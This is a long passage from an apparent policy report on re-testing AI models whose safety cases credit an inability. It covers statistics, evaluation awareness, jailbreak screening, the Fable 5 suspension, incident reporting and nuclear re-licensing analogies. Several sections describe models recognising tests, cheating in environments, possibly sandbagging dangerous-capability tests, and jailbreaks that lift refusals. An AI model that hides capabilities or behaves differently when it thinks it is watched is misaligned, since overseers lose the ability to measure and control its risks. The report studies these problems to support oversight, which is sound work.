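Suppose a filtered model fails all 60 trials in a re-test. If the trials are independent and its true success rate is p, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)^60, which is about 4.6 per cent when p is 5 per cent. The result therefore rules out success rates above roughly 5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, but not lower ones. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates this upper limit, so ruling out rates above 1 per cent takes about 300 failures in a row.

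A success rate of 5 per cent may be far too high for a safety case. With that success rate, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. One success may be enough in a cyberattack, where the attacker can often see which attempt worked.

The trials are also rarely independent. Developers often reach 60 by giving a model ten attempts at each of six tasks, and a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again for the same reason. A standard approximation converts such trials into an equivalent number of independent ones:

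equivalent trials = n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ),

where n is the total number of trials, k the number of attempts at each task, and ρ the correlation between attempts at the same task. At ρ = 0 repeated attempts are as informative as new tasks, and at ρ = 1 they add nothing.

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent trials | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 9% |
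| 0.5 | 11 | 24% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the highest success rate consistent with the test results. The developer can't estimate the correlation from a model that failed every time, because its results don't vary. The unfiltered sister model can help here too. If it tends to solve a task on all ten attempts or on none, the correlation is high and the developer needs more tasks rather than more attempts per task.

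Each round needs enough trials to support the claim by itself. If the method has improved, 60 failures last year and 60 this year can't be counted as 120, because last year's trials did not measure how the model performs with this year's scaffold.

These limits apply only to tasks like the ones in the test and methods like those the testers used. If every trial used the same poor scaffold, or if the model held back in all of them, the failures have a common cause that the correlation within tasks doesn't capture, and even ten thousand more such trials would not correct for it.

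### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly recognise tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and a model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models read records of conversations and coding sessions and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and among each company's closed models, the newest scored highest. Scores depended on how the question was worded, so Li and colleagues chose the most revealing questions for each model separately. Using one set for all models would have lowered scores by up to 0.08.

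A model that recognises a test does not necessarily underperform in it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from late 2026, warns that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, which could lead developers to overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour in real use. The study behind that warning, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in comparable real work. All six behaved worse in the tests, the opposite of what many people had feared.

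The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The model's guess about the purpose of the test mattered most. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that the test concerned respect for warnings, but only 22.8 per cent when they thought it concerned resistance to malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it the wrong one lowered it substantially. The tests were matched to real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

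Other results are mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that adding one line about a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating in one environment from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a finding about one model may not hold for its immediate successor.

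cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, draws attention to a figure from Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2: in 43 per cent of transcripts, signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a choice it made. For Opus 5.5 the figure was 36 per cent. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no indication of how far, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

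Nearly all of this evidence concerns conduct, such as cheating or ignoring a warning, while an inability claim concerns skill. There is much less evidence that models deliberately hide dangerous skills in ordinary testing. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report says a model might underperform on a dangerous-capability test because a person told it to, or of its own accord. Mowshowitz raised the same worry when GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests, though he admitted that his worry came more from a general concern about sandbagging than from the scores.

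An archived model doesn't get better at recognising tests, as new generations can. Any bias it had at the first test will probably still be there at the second, so a rise between the two is still informative. OpenAI found something similar across models, where those that scored better in the test also tended to behave better in real use. But a safety case must establish how far the model is from the danger level, and a constant bias could make that distance look too large every time.

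Following Hsu and Arnesen, the developer can look for such a bias by giving the archived model different accounts of a test's purpose and seeing whether the score changes. It can also use EvalDetectBench to find which of its tasks are easiest to recognise as tests, and replace them. A third option is to use its access to the model's internals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during tests as it did with real users.

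Fine-tuning on the dangerous task is a more direct check, because it rewards the model for doing well. Redwood Research argues that if a model holds back on many tasks, ordinary training is likely to remove the habit, and if it holds back on only a few, the odd pattern of scores may reveal it. The argument is weaker when there are few tasks. With ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, a model could hold back on just one test task, which it was never trained on.

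If the sister model scores well under the same conditions, the test doesn't cause every model with that training to hold back, and missing knowledge becomes a better explanation of the filtered model's failure. The filtered model might still be the only one holding back, but someone would have to explain why filtering caused that.

Sometimes these checks are inconclusive. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) both mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because the model seemed to recognise the tests. If a re-test also ends without a verdict, the developer should treat the credit as unrenewed, because the test has provided no new evidence for the claim of inability.

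### The cost of testing old models

Large developers keep many models in service, and a full programme would test each of them and its sister repeatedly. The computation is affordable, at least for cyberattacks. AISI's longer attempts cost about $10 each on average. At that price, running sixty attempts with each of ten old models and their ten sisters, four times a year, would cost about $48,000 annually.

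Staff time is likely to cost far more. Staff have to keep old software running, adapt new scaffolds to models they weren't designed for, and write new tasks. In biology, experts may also have to grade the answers. The developer can use the same tasks and scaffolds for all its models. It can also reuse tests on older models after the newest ones find them too easy.

Developers can also use the interval formula to save effort. With the rate and response time used above, a model with a margin of six doublings could go 21 months before its next test. A model with a margin of one doubling would need a new test after a month, and the developer would do better to stop relying on its inability.

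Developers can also reduce re-testing by starting with the strongest model. If it still fails with a new elicitation method, weaker models with the same filter will probably fail too. Anthropic's early practice of re-testing only its most capable model makes sense on that assumption. The assumption is less safe for designed inabilities, because the most capable model may also have the best filter. An older model whose filter missed more material could regain the capability first, so the developer needs to test at least one model for each version of the filter.

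A developer that finds even this too expensive can retire an old model, or stop claiming credit for inability and give the model the safeguards a capable one would need. It can do neither for copies already in circulation after the weights are released, so an open-weight model needs a margin large enough to last as long as people are likely to use it.

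## Tracking new techniques and incidents

Between scheduled re-tests, which may be months apart, someone may publish a better scaffold or report that an old model has done what its developer said it couldn't. The developer has to notice such news and work out whether it affects their model. The cyberattack template from Goemans and colleagues contains most of what this requires, split between two parts of the argument.

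In the part about elicitation, the developer has to show that its testers' methods were good enough. Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers continuously follow AI agent leaderboards on benchmarks such as SWE-bench (programming) and Cybench (security), as well as code shared on GitHub and papers on preprint servers, where they can learn how other people are enhancing similar models. The defeater is that testers can never see every improvement, because some people have reasons to keep theirs private. A state might also hold a private collection of software flaws that makes its fine-tuning better than any the developer could attempt. Goemans and colleagues therefore propose conservative thresholds, so that an unseen improvement doesn't by itself make the model dangerous. This means requiring a larger elicitation margin than published methods alone would justify.

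A new leaderboard record often combines a new model with a new scaffold, and only the scaffold is relevant to reassessing an older model. The most useful leaderboards list the same model twice with different set-ups, as ARC-AGI-3 did with GPT-6 Astra.

The other part of the template covers novel cyberattacks, which nobody can test for in advance because they are unlike any known attack. The developer must show that it monitors its own system, the products others build on it and the wider threat landscape. It would probably need help from specialist firms, government agencies and the centres where companies share threat information. A revision protocol, appended to the safety case, describes how the developer will update the case when circumstances change. An emergency protocol sets out how staff would take the system offline if the case appeared to be failing.

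Goemans and colleagues acknowledge two defeaters here. Harm could occur before the developer can notice it and respond, and developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down or withdraw it from sale. The template leaves both to be resolved in a fuller safety case.

This template attaches the revision protocol to novel attacks, but a better scaffold may only bring an old kind of attack within an old model's reach. If a developer copied the template exactly, its staff could follow every leaderboard and still have no written duty to revise the safety case when they find such a scaffold. When a safety case credits an inability, the revision protocol should cover new elicitation methods as well as new attacks.

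### Screening a reported technique

Most new techniques will make no difference to a given model, and a developer can't run a full re-test for each one. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a standing process in which the US government would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, try them on models across the industry, and then judge their severity. A developer could screen techniques for its own models in much the same way.

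Whether a new elicitation technique is relevant to a model depends partly on how users can access the model. A technique that requires fine-tuning is irrelevant if users can reach the model only through a chat window, but highly relevant if the model's weights are open. The model's general ability also matters, as the Naptime experiments showed with smaller models.

A developer should not dismiss a technique just because nobody has tried it on a particular model. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security. They tried an unmodified jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the model's predecessor, V3.2. It took about 15 minutes of effort and succeeded every time. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes, succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time. A developer should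 therefore keep old techniques on its list and try them on each new model, even if it believes it has dealt with them.

Staff then need to reproduce the result on the exact model and configuration the safety case covers, and have an expert check the output. Public claims can be hard to judge without this step. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes a researcher who claimed to have broken the model's safety controls soon after its launch. Anthropic replied that the demonstration did not bypass its classifiers, the separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. A third party could have settled the matter by repeating the demonstration.

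Finally, the developer has to decide how much the finding matters. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4. Assessors score how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many different tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can obtain it. The total sets a minimum severity, which assessors may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops and the finding counts as informational.

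Anthropic illustrates the comparison with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner available to attackers can now detect Log4Shell.

That is a sensible way to decide how urgently to fix a jailbreak, but it can mislead a developer who is checking a claim of inability. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that a model can't find flaws of a certain difficulty, and a new technique gets it to find one. If ten other models can find the same flaw, the technique scores zero on Anthropic's scale, yet the claim is false. The developer may still argue that the risk has hardly changed because attackers could already use the other models, but that argument doesn't restore the credit for inability.

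Unlike Anthropic's scale, the CNAS proposal has a separate question about whether a jailbreak works only for a single reply, throughout a conversation, or during long autonomous work. This matters for an inability claim because a model may answer one hard question correctly and still be unable to complete the larger task.

### What a jailbreak reveals about an inability

A jailbreak affects whether a model answers, not what it has learned. If filtering removed the relevant knowledge, a jailbroken model will answer incorrectly. A developer with a true designed inability can therefore treat most new jailbreaks as less urgent than a developer who depends on refusals can. But if a jailbreak alone produces accurate and dangerous help, the model already had the knowledge, and the developer mistakenly gave credit for an inability when the model was only refusing.

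DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how easily a tester could mistake refusal for inability. It refused every harmful request that Struppek and colleagues put to it directly, so a tester who stopped there would have recorded the same score as for a model with no relevant knowledge. Once jailbroken, it complied with almost every request and kept nearly all of its normal performance on tests of biology, chemistry and coding, though these tests measured general usefulness and not the danger of particular answers.

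A jailbreak can also succeed because the attacker's prompt contains the missing information, as the passages in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments did, or because the system looked it up. A person without the right expertise may mistake a fluent wrong answer for a success. To tell these explanations apart, the developer can compare the result with the output of the archived helpful-only version of the model.

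| Helpful-only version, without the technique | Released model, with the technique | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Refusals were the only obstacle, and the claim of inability was wrong from the start |
| Fails | Succeeds without outside information | The technique draws out a capability that earlier tests missed |
| Fails | Succeeds only with a search tool or supplied documents | The system can obtain what the model lacks |
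| Fails | Answers, but incorrectly | The technique removes refusals and the inability remains |

The second row matters most for monitoring between tests, because the same technique may raise other models' scores. The last row shows what a developer with a good filter should expect from an ordinary jailbreak.

### Public trackers

A few organisations now publish running comparisons of how well models withstand attack, so developers don't have to collect every technique themselves. FAR.AI launched one in July 2026, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into components, recombined them automatically and tried the results on four leading models under identical conditions. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity.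 They then estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for an attacker with the same tools.

FAR.AI drew on more than 60 publicly documented techniques. Each model faced 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that experts helped compose.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | Universal jailbreaks with expert guidance | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
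| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

On Gemini, experts found almost 13 times as many universal jailbreaks as random search did, using half as many attacks. A developer that screens its models only with an automated search could therefore greatly overestimate their robustness.

As with recovery costs, a successful search sets only an upper limit on the price. The $14,200 figure is a lower limit for this method only, and another method might be cheaper. If the 1,500 attacks were a fair sample of what the toolkit can produce and all of them failed, that would rule out a success rate above about 0.2 per cent for attacks of that kind.

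FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and held some attacks back. Five days after the launch, its chief executive, Adam Gleave, co-wrote *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), which says that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. So at least one of the two models with no recorded failures on the leaderboard could be broken by other means.

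The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, relies more on people. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which participants try to make anonymous models misbehave, and it uses their attacks in its own tests. By early December 2026 it had held 19 competitions, with 8.5 million conversations and over $1 million in prizes. It had also published reports on 78 models and built 17 benchmarks, whose questions it keeps private so they don't end up in training data.

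In its November 2026 competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 per cent succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, broke a model. One researcher's failure is therefore weak evidence that a model is secure, even if the researcher tried hard. In the published ranking, 0.3 per cent of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4 per cent against the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

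Gray Swan's rates are for a single attempt, and an attacker can make many. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 2.9 per cent on the company's benchmark of biological misuse. If attempts were independent, someone who made 24 of them would have an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, so an attacker would probably need more than 24, and a developer who monitors accounts might notice the attempts.

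Both trackers are limited as a source of warnings about an inability. They measure how often safeguards fail, and FAR.AI did not assess how useful the resulting answers would be to an attacker. So a high break rate for a filtered model is a reason to check its answers, but it isn't evidence that the filter failed. Both organisations also add results mainly when new models come out, while a credited inability often belongs to an older model still in service, so the developer itself has to run the new attacks on the older model.

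### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of a major commercial model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model with stronger safeguards on Fable, as are the later 5.2 versions. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable's scores are broadly comparable to Mythos's when Fable's classifiers don't intervene, and similar to those of the weaker Opus 4.8 when they do.

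On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to let any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards.

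The government had not published the order at the time, but reporters and lawyers have described it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order rests on powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence, and calls their use on an AI model unprecedented.

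Eighteen days after the order, Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had prompted Fable into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's 12 June statement had mentioned only that Fable identified a few minor, previously known flaws. The exploit code makes the finding somewhat more serious than the first statement suggested.

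Anthropic then repeated the work with weaker models and found that many of them, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight comparison models it named, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos and had involved only routine defensive work.

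The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes him as writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks and to disclose any malicious use of the models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

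The parties disagreed about how well Fable's safeguards contained the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, but nobody claimed that it lacked this ability. Anthropic had described Mythos 5, which has the same weights, as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model. The government's concern that a foreign service could use the ability also presupposed that the model had it. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier rather than making the underlying model less capable. The classifier blocked the reported technique over 99 per cent of the time, but it also interrupted more harmless programming work.

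The finding would have been far more damaging to a claim about a weaker model. If a developer had taken credit for Haiku 4.5 being unable to write such a demonstration, Anthropic's comparison would have refuted that claim, even though nobody was investigating Haiku. This is a good reason to test a reported technique on many models, as the CNAS proposal recommends. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities, so the new classifier does little to keep this ability from users unless the safeguards on Opus 4.8 block those requests too.

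It is less certain how serious the jailbreak was than whether it concerned safeguards. The comparison with weaker models comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in the result. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new versions of Fable's safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government has offered little detail. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026), and confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. Before the controls ended, CNAS described the jailbreak's severity as contested.

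The episode is also relevant to the template's emergency protocol. On the day it received the order, Anthropic took offline a model used by hundreds of millions of people, which shows that a developer can act quickly when it controls the servers. But Anthropic acted because the law required it to, and it objected that the finding didn't justify a recall. Goemans and colleagues' worry about incentives against shutdown therefore still applies.

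### Incident signals

A developer can also learn from how people use the model that a claim of inability is wrong. Misuse reports are the most obvious signal, though they are often vague. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them repair weapons, design explosives and plan attacks, and that Russian criminals have used jailbreaks in cyberattacks. Such reports show that people are trying to misuse models, but a report counts against a specific claim of inability only if it also identifies the model and shows that the model's help was correct and beyond the credited level.

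Near misses can be more informative than harmful incidents. Suppose an output filter blocks a dangerous answer from a model thought to lack the relevant knowledge. A team that counts only harmful incidents would record nothing, because the filter prevented any harm. But if an expert finds that the blocked answer was correct, the model has done what the safety case assumes it can't do. Developers who rely on inability should therefore have experts review a sample of blocked answers as well as those that reached users.

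Legitimate work can also reveal abilities that a developer's safety case had ruled out. A security firm might publish an account of how an older model helped it link several software flaws into one attack during an authorised test, when the developer had assumed that the model could manage only one at a time. Because no misuse occurred, the report may never reach the team that handles misuse, so someone responsible for the safety case has to read such accounts.

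Staff need records to investigate any of these signals. Anthropic requires customers' data from Fable to be available for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, a policy it describes as costly. If a technique becomes public three months after people began using it, 30 days of records will show recent cases but not the earliest ones.

The weight of a signal depends on how much likelier it is if the inability has failed than if it still holds. Bayes' rule gives

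odds of failure after the signal = odds before × P(signal if failed) / P(signal if intact).

Suppose the developer thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the inability had failed, or odds of 5 to 95. A signal then arrives that is ten times as likely if the inability has failed as if it still holds. The odds of failure become 50 to 95, which is a probability of 50/145, or about 34 per cent. The inability probably still holds, but the developer can no longer be as confident in it as before.

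Screening changes the likelihood ratio. People often post mistaken claims, so an unverified post might be only twice as likely to appear if the inability has failed as if it still holds. That would raise the probability of failure from 5 per cent to under 10. If staff then reproduce the result and an expert confirms the answer, the combined evidence could easily have a ratio of ten or far more. If the expert finds the answer wrong, the probability may return to roughly where it started.

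Two independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of ten, would raise the probability from 5 to 84 per cent, but ten news articles about one researcher's claim are worth little more than the claim itself. The result also depends on the prior. A single signal with a ratio of ten raises a prior of 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, and a prior of 20 per cent to about 71 per cent. Developers should write down their prior when they accept the claim of inability, since they may be tempted to choose a convenient one after an awkward report.

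### Why silence proves little

By the same rule, a developer learns little from hearing nothing. Suppose the chance of receiving a signal in any three months is 20 per cent if the inability has failed and 2 per cent, as a false alarm, if it holds. A signal is still ten times as likely after a failure as without one. But three months of silence is 80 per cent likely after a failure and 98 per cent likely without one, so it lowers the probability of failure only from 5 to about 4.1 per cent. New elicitation methods may have raised that probability by more over the same three months.

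The chance of hearing about a failure may be lower than 20 per cent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A company that handles reports this way could have few confirmed problems on record even if outsiders have found many.

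Confidentiality also keeps developers from learning about each other's failures. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign agreements that forbid them to disclose their findings without consent. It is unclear whether participants may tell another company that a technique also works on its model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers grade the severity of reports themselves, have a reputational incentive to grade them low, and may fear that a written record of a risk will help someone sue them.

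Reporting is becoming easier in some cases. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable accepts reports without a confidentiality agreement and lets researchers inform other affected companies. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. Better channels would make a lack of reports somewhat more informative, because honest researchers would have fewer reasons to keep quiet. But attackers would still gain by keeping a working technique secret, and some governments would still classify what they know.

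A lack of incident reports is weakest as evidence for open-weight models, because the developer has no records of what people do with their own copies. If the chance of hearing about a failure fell to 2 per cent every three months, and the chance of a false alarm to 0.2 per cent, three months without a report would lower the probability of failure only from 5 to 4.9 per cent. Goemans and colleagues also doubt that monitoring can catch harm from open models in time.

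Public research still provides some warning, as it did when Wei and colleagues published their tests of Evo 2. But academic teams choose which models to study, and they may never study most open-weight models. Struppek and colleagues write that a jailbreak that works on copies already in circulation can keep working indefinitely. The developer of an open-weight model should therefore test promising new techniques on its own copy as they appear, rather than wait for someone to report a failure.

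## How nuclear safety cases are reopened and credit is withdrawn

A developer that learns an old model has gained a dangerous capability can leave the safety case unchanged unless it has an obligation to act. US nuclear operators have several such obligations. A plant's licensing basis (the requirements, commitments and analyses that support its permission to operate) normally stays fixed so that the operator knows what it must comply with. The NRC may ask questions about the licensing basis at any time, but it usually has to meet a higher standard to make the operator change the plant.

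### Demanding information

Section 50.54(f) of the US federal nuclear regulations makes answering questions from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a condition of a reactor licence. At any time before the licence expires, even if it has found nothing wrong, the NRC may ask for written statements, signed under oath or affirmation, to help it decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. Unless it is only checking that the plant complies with its existing licensing basis, the NRC must first record its reasons and show that the issue's possible importance to safety justifies the work of answering.

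When several plants may share a problem, the NRC often sends them all the same questions in a generic letter. Operators may need months of new inspection and analysis to answer. Their answers don't change their licences, but do commit them to a description of the plant that the NRC can check.

The NRC's proposed overhaul of July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would amend the parts of section 50.54 on quality assurance and emergency planning but leave paragraph (f) unchanged.

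### The backfit rule

A backfit is a change that the NRC imposes on a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation because of a new rule or a new interpretation of an old one. eCFR's *Backfitting* contains the rule on such changes, section 50.109. The NRC last amended it in July 2024, and the July 2026 proposal would not change it. The NRC normally has to show that a backfit would substantially increase the protection of the public or national security, and that the increase justifies the cost to that plant. Its analysis may cover the risk of a radioactive release, workers' exposure to radiation, the cost of downtime, and any danger from making the plant more complicated.

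A simplified version of the cost test is

benefit = reduction in yearly accident probability × cost of an accident × years of operation left.

Suppose a modification would reduce the probability of a $10 billion accident by 1 in 100,000 per year at a plant with 20 years left to run. The expected benefit is $2 million, so a modification costing $5 million would fail the test. One costing $1 million would pass, but the NRC would still have to show that it improved protection substantially.

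The test doesn't apply when the NRC is bringing a plant into compliance with its licence, the regulations or the operator's written commitments. It also doesn't apply when a change is necessary for adequate protection of the public, or when the NRC is redefining what counts as adequate. If adequate protection requires a change, the NRC must impose it whatever it costs. Operators can ordinarily choose how to achieve that protection, and may consider cost when choosing. In an emergency, the NRC can act immediately and document its reasons afterwards.

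The exception is so explicit because of a 1987 court case. A federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule because it could have allowed the NRC to consider costs when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC issued a clearer version in 1988.

The reason for withdrawing credit therefore determines what the NRC has to prove. If a component no longer performs as the licence says it does, the NRC can demand compliance without a cost test. If the component still meets every requirement but new research suggests that the requirements were too weak, the NRC must either pass the cost test or show that the change is needed for adequate protection of the public.

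### The 50-degree rule

The clearest numerical trigger for reopening a safety case concerns the calculated peak temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around a reactor's fuel. If a large pipe broke and the reactor lost its cooling water, the fuel would heat up until the emergency cooling system took over. Operators use computer models to calculate the highest temperature the cladding would reach. Section 50.46, in eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, limits this calculated temperature to 2,200°F.

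Operators must estimate the effect of every change to the model and every error they discover in it. They report these effects to the NRC at least once a year. A change or error is significant if it moves the calculated peak by more than 50°F from the result of the last acceptable model. Smaller ones become significant together if

|ΔT₁| + |ΔT₂| + … + |ΔTₙ| > 50°F,

where each ΔT is the effect of one change or error and the bars mean that its sign is ignored. The operator then has 30 days to report to the NRC and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action.

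In an invented example, a model gives a peak of 2,050°F and the operator then discovers four problems with it.

| Discovery | Effect on the peak (°F) | Total with signs (°F) | Total without signs (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value for a fuel property | +18 | +18 | 18 |
| Mistake in calculating water flow | −14 | +4 | 32 |
| Wrong data for a pump | +11 | +15 | 43 |
| Programming error | −9 | +6 | 52 |

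The corrected peak is 2,056°F, only 6 degrees higher than before and 144 below the limit. No single error came near 50 degrees, but the fourth brings the sum of the absolute changes to 52, so the operator must report within 30 days. This requirement makes sense because four errors are evidence that the model is unreliable, even if their effects cancel out.

A smaller change can matter more if the plant is already close to the limit. Suppose another plant's model gives a peak of 2,180°F, and correcting an error adds 30 degrees. The change is below 50 degrees, but the new result of 2,210°F exceeds the limit, so the operator must report this as an event and propose immediate steps to comply.

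The 50-degree rule is closer to the problem of a fixed AI model than weld inspection is, because the reactor has not changed. The operator has only learned that its estimate of how the reactor would behave was wrong.

Applying the rule can't show that the 2,200°F limit itself is wrong. NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new criteria because research had identified further ways in which cladding can become brittle. Twelve years later, in July 2026, section 50.46 still contained the old limits, and the NRC had last amended it in 2007. Outsiders may also ask for a change, but the NRC can take just as long to answer. NRC's *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature* rejects two petitions that relied on data from fuel-damage experiments. The NRC opened the docket in 2009 and decided in 2021.

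Research can also justify giving a plant more credit. When the NRC revised section 50.46 in 1988, it explained that the calculation methods it had required were highly conservative and that real cladding temperatures would be much lower than those methods predicted. Operators may now use a realistic model instead if they account for its uncertainty.

The July 2026 proposal keeps the 50-degree threshold and the 30-day deadline in section 50.46. It would also add an optional section, 50.46a, which would give operators 60 days to report. Under that section, a change of more than one percentage point in the calculated oxidation of the cladding would also count as significant. Separately, an operator with an NRC-approved programme for validating its computer models could switch to a new method without asking the NRC first. That would speed up improvements, but the NRC would see fewer of them before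 operators relied on the results.

### Reviewing the whole case every ten years

All of these rules depend on someone noticing a problem, but a periodic safety review takes place whether or not anyone has. SSG-25, a guide published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2013, recommends that operators carry one out about every ten years. Operators compare the plant with current standards as well as those in force when it was licensed. The guide lists 14 subjects to examine, including the plant's actual condition, ageing, external hazards, experience at other plants and new research.

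The IAEA chose a ten-year interval between safety reviews partly because scientific knowledge and methods of analysis are likely to change in that time, and because small modifications to the plant add up. Reviewers examine each subject separately and then assess the findings together, since several minor weaknesses may amount to a serious one. If they discover an immediate danger, the operator should deal with it straight away, without waiting for the review to finish.

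In Britain, condition 15 of the standard nuclear site licence requires operators to have arrangements for reviewing and reassessing their safety cases. Operators normally carry out a major review every ten years, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation assesses. British law also requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means making an improvement unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the earlier example, the $5 million modification with a $2 million benefit fails the American test, but a British operator would have to make the modification unless it could show that spending two and a half times the benefit was grossly disproportionate. That could be difficult if the risk was serious.

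The United States has no equivalent ten-year review. The NRC has long maintained that continuous inspection, information demands and backfits achieve the same purpose. Licence renewal covers mainly ageing and doesn't reopen the whole licensing basis. The American approach allows a faster response to a known problem, but the British one is better at finding problems nobody has thought to look for. Ten years would be far too long to wait between reviews of a claim about an AI model's inability, but a full review at a shorter interval could catch several small changes that hadn't individually triggered one.

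### Boraflex in spent-fuel racks

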